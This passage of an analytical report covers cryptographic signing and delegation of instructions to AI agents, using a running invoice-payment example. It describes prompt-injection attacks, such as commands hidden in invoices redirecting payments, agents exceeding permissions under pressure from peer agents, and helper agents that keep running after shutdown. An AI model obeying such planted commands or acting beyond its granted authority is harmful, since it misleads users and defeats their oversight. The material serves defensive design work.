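2. It computes k, a hash of R, A and M. A hash is a fixed-length number that changes unpredictably if any character of the input changes.
3. It computes s = r + ka. The signature consists of R and s.

The checker recalculates k and tests whether sB = R + kA. A genuine signature passes because (r + ka)B = rB + k(aB). If someone changes "500 euros" to "5,000 euros", k changes and the two sides no longer match. An impostor who doesn't know the private key a would have to find an s that satisfies the equation without it, which as far as anyone knows is about as hard as recovering a.

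The signer and the checker must hash exactly the same characters. "500 euros" and "500.00 euros" mean the same to a person but have different hashes. *Intent Provenance Protocol (IPP)* (Haberkamp, 2026), a proposed standard for signed instructions to agents, therefore has software sort the fields of each message and remove extra spaces before signing.

The phone signs each message together with an expiry time and a nonce, a number that the checker accepts only once, so that nobody can reuse a copied message. The checker needs to store each accepted nonce only until the message expires, because after that it would reject the message anyway. Nonces also prevent accidental repeats. If the connection drops just after a payment and the agent resends the message, the payment tool detects that the nonce has already been used and doesn't pay twice.

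### Paying one invoice

Suppose Maria gets an invoice for 480 euros from a printing firm and tells her agent, "Pay this invoice, at most 500 euros, today." A person would understand this, but for software the request must specify which invoice she means, which account to pay, and whether the limit applies to each payment or to the total. An app on her phone turns the request into a structured permission. It contains a hash of the invoice, the printer's account number, a total limit of 500 euros, an expiry time of midnight, the names of the agent and the payment tool, and a nonce. The phone shows her the details and signs them when she approves.

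1. The harness checks the signature against the public key that Maria registered when she set up the agent. It also checks that the permission names this agent and hasn't expired, and stores it where the model can't edit it.
2. The model plans the work. It reads the invoice, perhaps looks for an email confirming that the brochures arrived, and asks the payment tool to send 480 euros to the printer.
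3. The payment tool checks the permission again for itself. It compares the requested account and amount with the signed ones, confirms that the request comes from Maria's agent, and looks for the nonce in its list.
4. If everything matches, the tool makes the payment and records the nonce as used.

The second check matters more than the first because the model reads other people's documents between the two. If the harness made the only check, a command hidden in the invoice could redirect the payment after Maria's genuine instruction had passed.

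The table shows where various attacks on this system would fail.

| What the attacker does | What stops the payment |
|---|---|
| Sends an unsigned request for 5,000 euros that reads just like Maria's | The harness creates no permission, so the payment tool refuses even if the model believes the message |
| Attaches the signature from Maria's real permission | The signature doesn't fit the new text |
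| Signs the request with another key | The harness and the tool both use the key that Maria registered |
| Sends Maria's signed permission a second time | The tool has already recorded the nonce |
| Hides a different account number in the invoice | The account doesn't match the signed one |

The unsigned look-alike can still do harm before it reaches the payment tool. Unless the harness discards unsigned messages, the model will read the message and may do something that requires no permission, such as emailing the sender a list of Maria's suppliers. The check also has to cover every route to an action. Maxwell (2026) points out in *Epistemic Guard* that a program standing between an agent and its tools controls the agent only if the agent has no other way to act, such as direct access to a command line. Ash had that access, so a careful check in one tool would have left Ash's files exposed.

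### Whose key, and whose check

The recent proposals put signatures in different places. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes authenticated prompts, which cover every instruction an agent receives or writes for itself. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) adds integrity hashes to the text the model reads. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a signed record that travels with a task from agent to agent. *AGENTCAP* (2026) covers single permissions, each for one action on one resource.

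| Proposal | What carries a signature or hash | Who produces it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajagopalan and Rao | Each instruction, its parent instruction and its policy | The agent's software | Software at each tool |
| Neelou and colleagues | Each input to the model | The A2AS software | Software before the model reads it |
| Dalugoda | A person's authorization and each later handover | Whoever issues the record | Any agent that receives it |
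| Haberkamp | A person's goal and limits | The person, then each agent that delegates | Software before each action, with a central registry |
| *AGENTCAP* | One permitted action | A policy engine | A gateway in front of the tools |
| Maxwell | Records of what the tools did | A program separate from the agent | Software before the agent replies or saves a memory |

Among these, only Haberkamp's protocol requires the person's own signature on the original instruction. With authenticated prompts, the agent's software looks up the logged-in user's credentials and role, builds a policy from them, and signs the first instruction with the agent's key. If an impostor uses Maria's open session, the software will sign the impostor's words and correctly record that they came through her login. The scheme protects the task after login, when documents and other agents might alter it.

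In one A2AS example, a tag with an eight-character hash encloses the user's request. Anyone can compute an ordinary hash, so it can't show who wrote the text. Neelou and colleagues compare their method to HMAC, which mixes a secret key into the hash so that outsiders can't produce a valid one. Even with a key, a correct hash shows only that the text hasn't changed since the software wrapped it. In another example, a correctly tagged block contains a batch of emails, and one of them includes a hidden command that the model still has to notice and ignore.

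Dalugoda's record, called an HDP token, names the person who authorized the task, describes the task and lists every handover. The receiving software runs seven checks, including the expiry time, the signatures, gaps in the list of handovers, and whether the token belongs to the current session. It needs only a public key, the session's identifier and a clock, so it can work offline. But HDP "provides the record, not the enforcement". If a hidden command makes an agent send a payment without a token, an auditor can discover the gap after the money has gone. A misled agent can also add a genuine entry that misdescribes what it is doing, and the entry will pass all seven checks. In the first version, the issuer's key signs every entry, so the record shows that the issuer logged a handover but doesn't prove which agent made it.

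Maxwell's Epistemic Guard signs a record of each tool call, including whether it succeeded. It sorts information into seven kinds by origin and provides no way to sign two of them: text the model wrote and untrusted text from tools. The memory store accepts only signed entries, so an agent can't save "Maria approved the deletion" as a verified fact just because it wrote that sentence in a summary. Hu had recommended something similar after finding that summaries often lost the warning that a claim was unverified. The restriction is sensible because a signature on the model's text would show only that the model wrote it, and a later reader could easily mistake the signature for evidence that the text was true.

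### Handing on part of a permission

Maria's agent might have one helper agent read the invoice and another make the payment. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) divides this into three steps, each with its own credential. Maria authorizes a coordinating agent, the coordinator gives each helper a more limited permission, and the helper proves its identity to outside services.

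A handover should never expand permissions. Rajagopalan and Rao enforce this by letting a new instruction use only the resources that the parent instruction, the tool and the organisation all allow and none of them bans. Suppose Maria's permission covers invoices and payments but bans payroll records. If a hidden command makes the agent request invoices and payroll records for its helper, the helper gets only the invoices. Permissions provably can't grow, because the allowed resources are an intersection of sets, which contains only items found in every set.

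Haberkamp applies the same rule to expiry times, spending limits and the number of further handovers. A helper must also refuse any order that goes beyond what its token permits, even one from the agent that created the helper, because "the token is the authority, not the parent agent."

These rules only check that each helper's permission doesn't exceed its parent's, so they don't limit total spending. An agent with a 500-euro limit could give two helpers limits of 500 euros each, and together they could spend 1,000 euros. The payment tool therefore has to count all payments against Maria's original permission.

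Haberkamp's own example shows why the choice of limit matters. A chief financial officer asks an assistant to move idle cash into short-term treasuries, and the agents make 11 transfers totaling $340 million. The sample token for such a task caps each transaction at $50 million but sets no overall cap. The transfers average about $31 million, so all 11 could pass. The protocol has a field for total exposure, which would catch this if the officer filled it in.

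Maria may also want to cancel a token. HDP has no list of cancelled tokens, so a token works until it expires. The default is 24 hours, though Dalugoda recommends minutes for sensitive work. Someone who steals a token can use it until then, but only in the session it was issued for. Haberkamp's protocol uses a revocation registry, an online service that tracks cancelled tokens. Agents check it every five seconds by default, and should check again immediately before a large payment or a deletion. If Maria cancels a token, the registry also cancels every token derived from it.

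The registry makes cancellation fast, but agents then depend on it. An agent that can't reach the registry must stop unless its token allows a grace period, so an outage could halt every agent that uses it. Expiry seems good enough for a single invoice due today, but a permission that lasts for months needs some way to be cancelled. Dalugoda also objects that every token in Haberkamp's protocol must contain a seal made with Haberkamp's own founding key, which ties other organisations' systems to a third party.

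### What OAuth already does

Companies already widely use OAuth 2.0 to let a program act for a person. Maria logs in to an authorization server and approves limited access to her account. The server gives the agent an access token to present to the payment service, so the agent never needs her password.

This shows that the agent may use Maria's account, but not that Maria wrote the latest instruction. An access token that allows payments will normally work for any payment the agent decides to make, including one an impostor requested. To prevent that, the token would have to be limited to one specific payment, or the payment service would have to get Maria's approval each time.

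OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a related standard, lets a program swap one token for another and record who is acting on whose behalf. These records can be nested to describe a chain of agents. According to Dalugoda, the main differences are that each OAuth exchange produces a new token and requires a reachable server, while an HDP token carries the whole history and can be checked offline. The two could work together, with OAuth controlling access and HDP recording how the task was passed on.

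South and colleagues' 2025 paper on authenticated delegation also builds on OAuth. It adds credentials that identify the agent and describe what the user has delegated to it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), which cites that paper, tested a prototype that produces evidence of what agents output and how they received their tasks. The tests included agents spread over three zones of Amazon's cloud.

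Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that existing standards cover most of what agents need. Their draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, treats an agent as software with its own identifier and short-lived keys. It bars the language model from accessing any credentials, so that a hidden command can't make the model reveal or misuse them. It also advises against static API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs, because anyone who obtains one can use it and the key doesn't show who is using it.

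The draft mainly covers how an agent proves its identity to other services, whereas Maria has to prove her identity to the agent. It also doesn't cover how to translate a task in ordinary language into specific permissions. In the invoice example, the app did this when it turned Maria's sentence into an account number and a limit. If the app had made a mistake there, the signature would still have been valid.

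### CaMeL: tracking data without signing it

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, protects the agent's plan without signing prompts. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a small program, without reading outside documents. A second, quarantined model reads the documents and extracts information from them, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks that origin against security policies before each tool call.

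For Maria's invoice, the privileged model might plan to read the file, extract the amount and account number, and make one payment. A command hidden in the invoice can't add a second payment, because the plan was complete before any model read the invoice. The command could still cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong account number. But the software labels that number as coming from the invoice, so a policy that requires account numbers to come from Maria's list of suppliers could block the payment.

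CaMeL treats the original request as genuine, so if an impostor sends it, the system will protect the impostor's plan from interference. A signature on the request would address this problem, while CaMeL protects against documents that Maria never signed. Neelou and colleagues object that CaMeL takes extra time and computing and requires developers to restructure their applications, which they consider impractical in many cases. A company might accept these drawbacks for an agent that makes payments but not for one that drafts replies.

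### Telling the model, or leaving it out

After software verifies a signature, it can pass the model confirmation that the message is authentic and let the model choose what to do. Alternatively, the software can allow or block the action directly, regardless of the model's output.

Telling the model the source of an instruction can help because no list of rules can cover every instruction, and the model can use the source when it has to decide, for example, whose preferences to follow in a report. A2AS does this with tags and written security rules in the model's context, which developers can add without retraining the model. Its software can reject text with a bad hash, but the model has to interpret the rules about trusted and untrusted text. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret these rules differently, and that small models may not reason well enough to follow them.

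*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) measured how such marks affect models. In one experiment with 24 tasks, models had to decide whether to take a protected action based on a claim that was true in one version of the task and false in the other. In the false version, Claude chose the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim came with authenticated delegation, and Nemotron 33 to 38 points more often. Both models showed similar increases in the true version. The mark made them more likely to act but no better at telling true claims from false ones, as expected when the claim is the same in both versions. The experiment also combined proof of identity with a grant of authority, so it can't show which of them had the effect.

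In a second experiment with 60 tasks, Claude never acted on false claims and Llama did so 98% of the time, whether the message was unsigned or carried a particular mark of provenance. The mark reduced Nemotron's rate from 50% to zero, but also made it much less likely to act on true claims. A developer who relies on the model to respond sensibly to a mark would have to test each new model.

In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) leave the decision to software but have it take into account what the model reports. The agent must state in a fixed format what it intends to do and why. A server compares these claims with its own records of the user's intent, the tool and the policy. With Maria's limit of 500 euros, an agent that declares a payment of up to 490 euros and then requests 480 would pass this check, because 480 ≤ 490 ≤ 500. A request for 495 would fail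 because it exceeds what the agent declared, even though it is within Maria's limit.

The server blocks contradictions and sends uncertain cases to a person. It becomes stricter if the model reports high uncertainty, but does not become more lenient if the model reports confidence. The same one-way rule suits writing style.

There seems to be a strong case for having software check signatures before payments, deletions and changes of control. An impostor who fools the model can then make it waste time or request the wrong action, but the model can't supply the missing signature. Marks that the model reads are still useful for the many smaller decisions that no tool checks, but they shouldn't be the only protection for anything irreversible.

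### Costs and test results

Checking signatures takes little time. Dalugoda puts one Ed25519 check at under 100 microseconds and checking a token with ten handovers at under two milliseconds. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, signed the requests that models send to tools and measured at most 9.4 milliseconds per check on small devices. Rajagopalan and Rao report an overhead of 1.8%. A language model often takes seconds to respond, so people would hardly notice these delays. Checking an online registry adds network time, and asking Maria to approve every payment would take far longer than any of the calculations.

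The results against attacks look excellent, but they need some interpretation:

| Tests by | Result |
|---|---|
| Rajagopalan and Rao | Detected every attack in six categories, with no false alarms |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Rejected over 98.7% of expired, malformed, replayed or forbidden requests |
| Zhu and Wang | Allowed none of 96 clear contradictions |
| Maxwell | Blocked all 100 unauthorized memory entries and accepted all 200 authorized ones |

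Most of these tests show that the software follows its own rules. A program that checks signatures correctly should reject every altered message, so a score of 100% is expected and doesn't show that the rules cover everything an attacker might try. In a separate test by Zhu and Wang, existing controls already kept all 12 attacks from going straight through, so the new check had little room to improve security.

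Rajagopalan and Rao call their six attack categories exhaustive, but none involves an impostor who has logged in as the user. They are also withholding the full details of their evaluation until a conference accepts the paper, so readers can't see how many attacks they tried. In one category, an attacker rephrases a forbidden request, and the defence uses a model to score how far an action has drifted from the original request. A perfect result there can't come from cryptography alone, and an adaptive attacker might find wording that the scoring model accepts. Jamshidi and colleagues' rate of 98.7% is lower than a pure signature check should achieve. Their analysis suggests a possible reason, that clock errors and network delays leave a small opening for replayed requests.

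Epistemic Guard both checks signatures and judges language. Besides protecting memory, it compares the agent's replies with signed records to catch false claims, such as that an email was sent when the tool had failed. A small language model first identifies the sentences that make such claims. In 60 live tests, the system caught 25 of 26 unsupported replies but also flagged 13 of 34 acceptable ones. The signatures were reliable throughout, and the errors came from matching the records to ordinary prose.

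None of these tests measured how often real owners would sign something by mistake, lose their phones or give up because of repeated requests for approval. Those rates would affect Maria more than a few milliseconds would.

### Adoption and standards

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed the requests it sent to websites. The signature lets a site confirm that the visitor is ChatGPT Agent, but it doesn't show who instructed the agent. The survey doesn't report how many agents verify signed instructions from their owners, and the number could well be zero.

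The survey relied on public documents and demonstrations instead of technical tests, so it may have missed features that companies don't advertise. It still suggests that agents' identities are a low priority for many developers. Of the 30 agents, only seven published stable identifying details and network addresses that websites could check, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

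Signature checks might spread fastest through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools that 20 of the 30 agents supported. Jamshidi and colleagues put their checks at this connection, as did Maxwell. A payment company that required signed permissions there could protect its customers whichever model they used, without waiting for every agent developer to change its harness.

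Standards bodies have started to work on this, though mostly on identifying agents. By September 2026, an IETF working group on software identity had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with its own version. HDP and the Intent Provenance Protocol are individual drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF, so their publication doesn't mean that the IETF supports them.

In the United States, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a NIST project to demonstrate working systems for agent identity. NIST asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify and authorize agents, keep records that nobody can later deny, and limit prompt injection. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST was still planning the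 project in November, so companies that want signed instructions now have to choose among competing designs.

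## What verified identity leaves unsolved

Suppose Maria's agent now requires her signature before every payment and deletion. An impostor who copies her style can no longer trigger either. But a valid signature shows only that somebody signed a particular message with her key. It doesn't show that Maria signed it, that the message is true, or that the agent understood what she wanted.

### Whoever holds the key

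A signature check can't distinguish Maria from a thief who has her unlocked phone. Access tokens are easier to steal than signing keys because a program sends the token itself with each request. Anyone who gets a copy can use it. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, summarizes this as "possession implies usability".

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents where Ash tried to publish its false accusation, exposed about 1.5 million of these tokens, according to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by Wiz, the security company that found the flaw in early 2026. Later accounts, such as Tran (2026), *Lessons from Moltbook*, repeat the figure. Within minutes of looking, Wiz's researchers found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is normally harmless because the database limits what its holder can read, but Moltbook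 hadn't set those limits. Anyone who copied an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent, though Wiz doesn't report that any attacker did so. The maintainer closed the last gap a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact.

Even a token that had not been stolen was weak evidence of who was posting. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and a person could post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request. The database also held private messages, and Tran notes that an impostor can copy the familiar tone and shared details in them.

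Signatures would have reduced the damage, since a site that checks them needs to store only public keys, which are useless to a thief. But Wiz could write to the database as well as read it. An attacker with that access might have replaced an agent's public key with their own, and the site would then have accepted the attacker's signatures as the agent's.

### Whose key it is

Maria can avoid this problem with her own agent by scanning a code from her phone when she sets it up. A large company can't do that for everyone, so it looks up keys in a directory and has to trust whoever runs the directory.

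Encrypted messaging apps have the same difficulty. When Alice writes to Bob on Signal or WhatsApp, a server gives her Bob's public key. A dishonest or hacked server could give her a different key and read the conversation. The apps therefore offer an authentication ceremony, in which Alice and Bob compare numbers or scan a code to confirm that they have each other's real keys. People often skip the ceremony or make mistakes in it, so some researchers have proposed showing Alice the social media profiles linked to the key and asking whether they are Bob's.

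*Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Alatawi, Rahaman and Saxena, 2026) tested this idea against a simulated dishonest server. The 30 participants, most of whom rated their own security skills as proficient, each judged 40 profiles. They accepted 96% of the profiles that stood for the real Bob, 2% of profiles of unrelated people, and 93% of fakes that used Bob's name and picture. Acceptance was therefore almost no evidence that the key was Bob's rather than an impersonator's (a likelihood ratio of about 1.03).

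That result follows largely from the design. The fakes matched the originals in everything the app displayed, and the participants knew nothing else about Bob. They spent about 31 seconds on each kind of account, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. Alatawi and colleagues call 93% a lower bound for the general public, but skill may hardly matter when the app shows no differences. A friend who already knew Bob's account name could do better. The researchers had also created the "real" accounts for the study, so those accounts had no long history to check.

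One remedy is for Alice to check Bob's key against a source outside the app, such as a number that he reads out in person. Another is key transparency, where a public log of which key belongs to which account lets the apps detect a server that substitutes a key. But the log doesn't show whether the account called Bob belongs to the Bob Alice has in mind.

### When the owner loses the key

If Maria's private key exists only on her phone and she loses the phone, nobody can recompute the key. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) compares ways of storing passkeys, which are signing keys that websites accept instead of passwords. Passkeys tied to one device offer no easy recovery. Synced passkeys are copied to the owner's other devices, which helps Maria only if she still has one of them. She may also forget the master password.

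Once every copy is gone, the owner has to prove who she is another way. *0xPass* (2026), a design for cryptocurrency accounts, falls back on a long passphrase or on master keys kept offline, with an identity check if necessary. *SoK* (2026), a survey of key recovery in financial technology, covers backup devices, 24-word phrases and trusted parties who verify the owner's identity. Alatawi and colleagues discuss an older proposal in which a helper who recognises the owner issues a temporary code. They point out that a convincing fake account could fool the helper.

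The recovery process can undo the security of the key, because a thief who persuades someone to replace Maria's key doesn't need to steal it. Attackers used Meta's support tool to get into other people's accounts in roughly this way. The best protection is probably a second key that Maria registers at the same time as the first and keeps in a drawer, because recovery then requires the same kind of evidence as an ordinary login. Without a second key, it helps to delay the replacement. One scheme in the survey includes a challenge window when a key changes, presumably so that the real owner can object, but an owner who really has lost her phone has to wait.

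### A genuine signature on a false claim

An agent may also read signed material from people who aren't its principals. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) asked agents to choose between two software packages. One publisher's description contained a false claim about the rival package, for example that its developers had abandoned it. The publisher used its own account and the description contained no instruction, so there was no impersonation or prompt injection to detect.

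Without a defence, the claim led the agent to choose the publisher's package in all 72 cases. When a valid signature was attached, the agent still chose it in 69. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although the signature showed only that the publisher had released the package. In a related test where the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package, but Claude Opus 5 chose it 60% of the time.

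Louck and colleagues propose checking a speaker's standing, or whether the speaker is entitled to make a claim about a given subject. For example, a publisher may describe its own package but can't declare a competitor's package dead. Software can check this against the registry's ownership records without knowing whether the claim is true, though a model first has to find the claim in the text. Across 13 further models, removing sentences that failed the check lowered the attack's success rate from 51% to 10%. Labelling each description with its publisher's name didn't help, because the agents repeated the label but still accepted the claim. The check doesn't catch publishers who lie about their own products.

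### The confused deputy

*Proof-of-Continuity* retells a case that Norman Hardy described in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory. A user told it to save its debugging output under the name of a billing file in that directory. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. It has legitimate powers, and someone who lacks them misleads it into using them on their behalf.

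*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes the confused deputy problem from token theft. A thief copies a credential and uses it from somewhere else, but a confused deputy uses its own credential, so checking that the credential is genuine does not detect the misuse.

A correctly identified person may also ask for data they aren't allowed to see. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a logged-in employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent to permissions that everyone in the chain of requests holds. The agent in the example would then have no more access to salaries than the employee has.

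That rule is less useful when the misleading request comes from a document. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who lets an agent summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its task was read-only, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. If the user is allowed to make payments, everyone in the chain holds the permission, because the stranger who wrote the message isn't part of it. To stop the payment, the read-only limit has to be passed along with the task, and the payment tool has to check it.

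### Authenticated peers that ask for too much

Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, measured how often an agent exceeds its permission when another, correctly identified agent asks it to. The user had asked the first agent for a short factual briefing, and releasing it to outsiders required separate approval. The second agent helped check the facts, then pressed the first to release the briefing.

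In the comparison of defences, the software authenticated every sender, but in 47.5% of 80 cases the agent still requested an action its user hadn't approved. When the agent could also see which sources and earlier reports each report's claims came from, the rate rose to 76% (61 of 80 cases). When it instead received instructions to check the evidence and its permissions, along with the results of trusted checks on the evidence, the rate fell to 15%.

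Boots doesn't establish why showing the ancestry made things worse. The agent may have treated the extra detail as a sign that the work was ready for release, but the experiment didn't test this. The experiment also used only one small model, Qwen3-4B, on two fictional tasks. It included no false identities, so it can't show how much authentication helps against impostors. It does show that a model can be told who is asking, get the facts right and still request an action it has no permission to take.

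The wording of the request also mattered. In a separate comparison, unauthorized requests rose from 43% to 97% when the second agent reminded the first that it had already agreed to help with the briefing, although the agreement and the permissions were the same in both versions. Ordinary software blocked every unauthorized request before it took effect, and in the comparison of defences the agents still completed all their legitimate tasks.

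### When a verified label raises trust too far

A label can be accurate and still lead an agent to trust the wrong source. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this by testing 16 agent systems on TrustFork, a set of 1,890 tasks. In each task, a main model, the orchestrator, divides the work among four other models, its subagents. One subagent has a harmful or careless goal and the other three follow the user's wishes. The orchestrator may see labels showing each subagent's model, its tier (top or budget) or whether it shares the orchestrator's model family. In some tasks the labels are false.

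When the risky subagent's advice conflicted with evidence from another subagent, the orchestrators followed the risky advice 72% of the time, averaged across the systems. False family labels also raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator received the risky response, from 26% to 75%. This increase may overstate the effect of the labels, because the mix of models behind the labels could change too.

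Attestation, which proves that the labels are genuine, looks like the obvious remedy. Mao and colleagues tried it with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, in three harnesses, and also tried hiding the labels. Terminal harm is a score from 0 to 100 for the damage left at the end of a task:

| Harness | Terminal harm with ordinary labels | With attested labels | With hidden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
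| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 |

Attestation increased the harm in all three harnesses, though the increase in OpenClaw is too small to mean much. Mao and colleagues think attestation made the labels more credible without making them more relevant. That seems plausible, because the danger came from the subagent's goal, which can't be inferred from a truthful statement of its model. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures (eight kinds of failure in each harness), but final harm still rose slightly in two of the three harnesses.

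These results concern subagents, not human principals. An orchestrator can reasonably judge a subagent by its work and ignore its name, but an agent needs to know who its owner is to decide whose orders to follow. The same risk still applies to human principals, because an agent might take proof of Maria's identity as a reason to believe everything in a document she forwards.

### What a permission doesn't say

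Maria signs a permission for the agent to pay the printing firm up to 500 euros. The brochures then arrive with the wrong logo. The payment would be within the limit and go to the right account, but she would probably want the agent to wait.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) separates two questions that arise just before an agent acts: whether the action follows the rules, and whether it is what the user wanted. The first has a definite answer that software can check again afterwards, while the second can only be estimated. The paper therefore objects to calling intent "verified". It criticises the name of *Verifiable Intent*, a 2026 standard from Mastercard and Google, but accepts its cryptography. The standard ties a purchase to signed limits such as the amount, the merchant and the time. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions but doesn't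 claim to enforce them.

Bhatia and Neuman also argue that nobody can confirm intent even after the agent has acted, because a person's state of mind isn't observable and later feedback depends on how things turned out. That claim seems too strong for simple requests. If Maria asked for a train to Lyon and the agent booked one to Lille, she can confirm that she wanted Lyon. The argument is more convincing for open-ended tasks, where she may not have had a view on a detail until she saw the result.

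They suggest reporting the two answers separately and requiring more confidence before actions that are harder to undo. The confidence threshold is hard to set because a developer has no reliable record of users' intentions against which to test it.

### Narrow permissions and second checks

A permission that covers only one invoice, one account and one day leaves little room for theft, confusion or misunderstanding. Checking such a permission takes about as long as checking a signature. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system that runs outside the model, took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision.

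Narrow permissions can also leave people stuck halfway through a task. Bhatia and Neuman imagine an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat, after which the letting agency's agent demands the tenant's full bank history. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the tenant loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated, or decided the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to explain the choice to the user before it stops, but the user may be asleep or offline.

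For actions that the permission doesn't clearly cover, the agent can ask Maria to confirm on her phone. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for her confirmation to count as a second factor. Someone who has taken over the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that follows. A one-time code fails the second condition because it doesn't specify an action.

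The text shown on the phone matters too. In one example, a hijacked agent emails a report to the user's boss and secretly copies in an outsider. The researchers used 15 language models as approvers. All 15 approved the request when it used the agent's own description, but all 15 refused when trusted software generated the request from the actual email. Across a wider set of attacks, using the software's text instead of the agent's raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that looked similar, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

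In these experiments, confirming on a separate phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer, though it presumably would if an attacker controlled that computer. Kodathala and colleagues used a simulated human approver rather than real people, and an agent that flooded it with requests still succeeded 45 to 60% of the time.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a similar design, calls no extra models, so the only added delay is the time the person takes to decide. But people often decide by habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those reports, the user had switched off approvals altogether, often to avoid hundreds of requests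 per session. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests, especially under time pressure.

The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these figures to justify a change to its own product, and testers in an artificial project had less to lose than people working on their own files. Still, the gap between the testers and the automated check is wide, and the independent studies describe the same habit of approving requests.

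Confirmation may still be useful despite these figures. Anthropic also reports that users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. People may pay more attention when a question is rarer and concerns something they understand. An agent that asks Maria about every file will teach her to approve everything, so it would do better to ask only about the two or three actions a week that she couldn't undo.

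### How traits and keys fail

A biometric or a writing style fails when somebody imitates it well enough, and improvements in imitation weaken it for everyone at once. Better imitation doesn't help anyone forge a cryptographic signature, but someone can still steal the signing key, its owner can lose it, or an agent can misuse the authority it gives.

Token theft can be as hard to notice as imitation, because copying a token leaves the original in place. Maria may learn of it only from her bank statement. Once she notices, she can cancel the key and register another, which she can't do with a copied voice or writing style. Every agent that checks for cancelled keys will then refuse the old one.

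Cancelling a key works only if the cancellation reaches everything already running under that key's authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a cancellation must interrupt agents mid-task, because a check at the start of the task would miss a later cancellation. It also describes helper agents that keep running after someone shuts down the agent supervising them.

If a hidden request leads the agent to misuse Maria's key and pay a stranger, she has to change what the key allows. Replacing it won't help, because the old key was working properly and a new one will authorize the same mistake.
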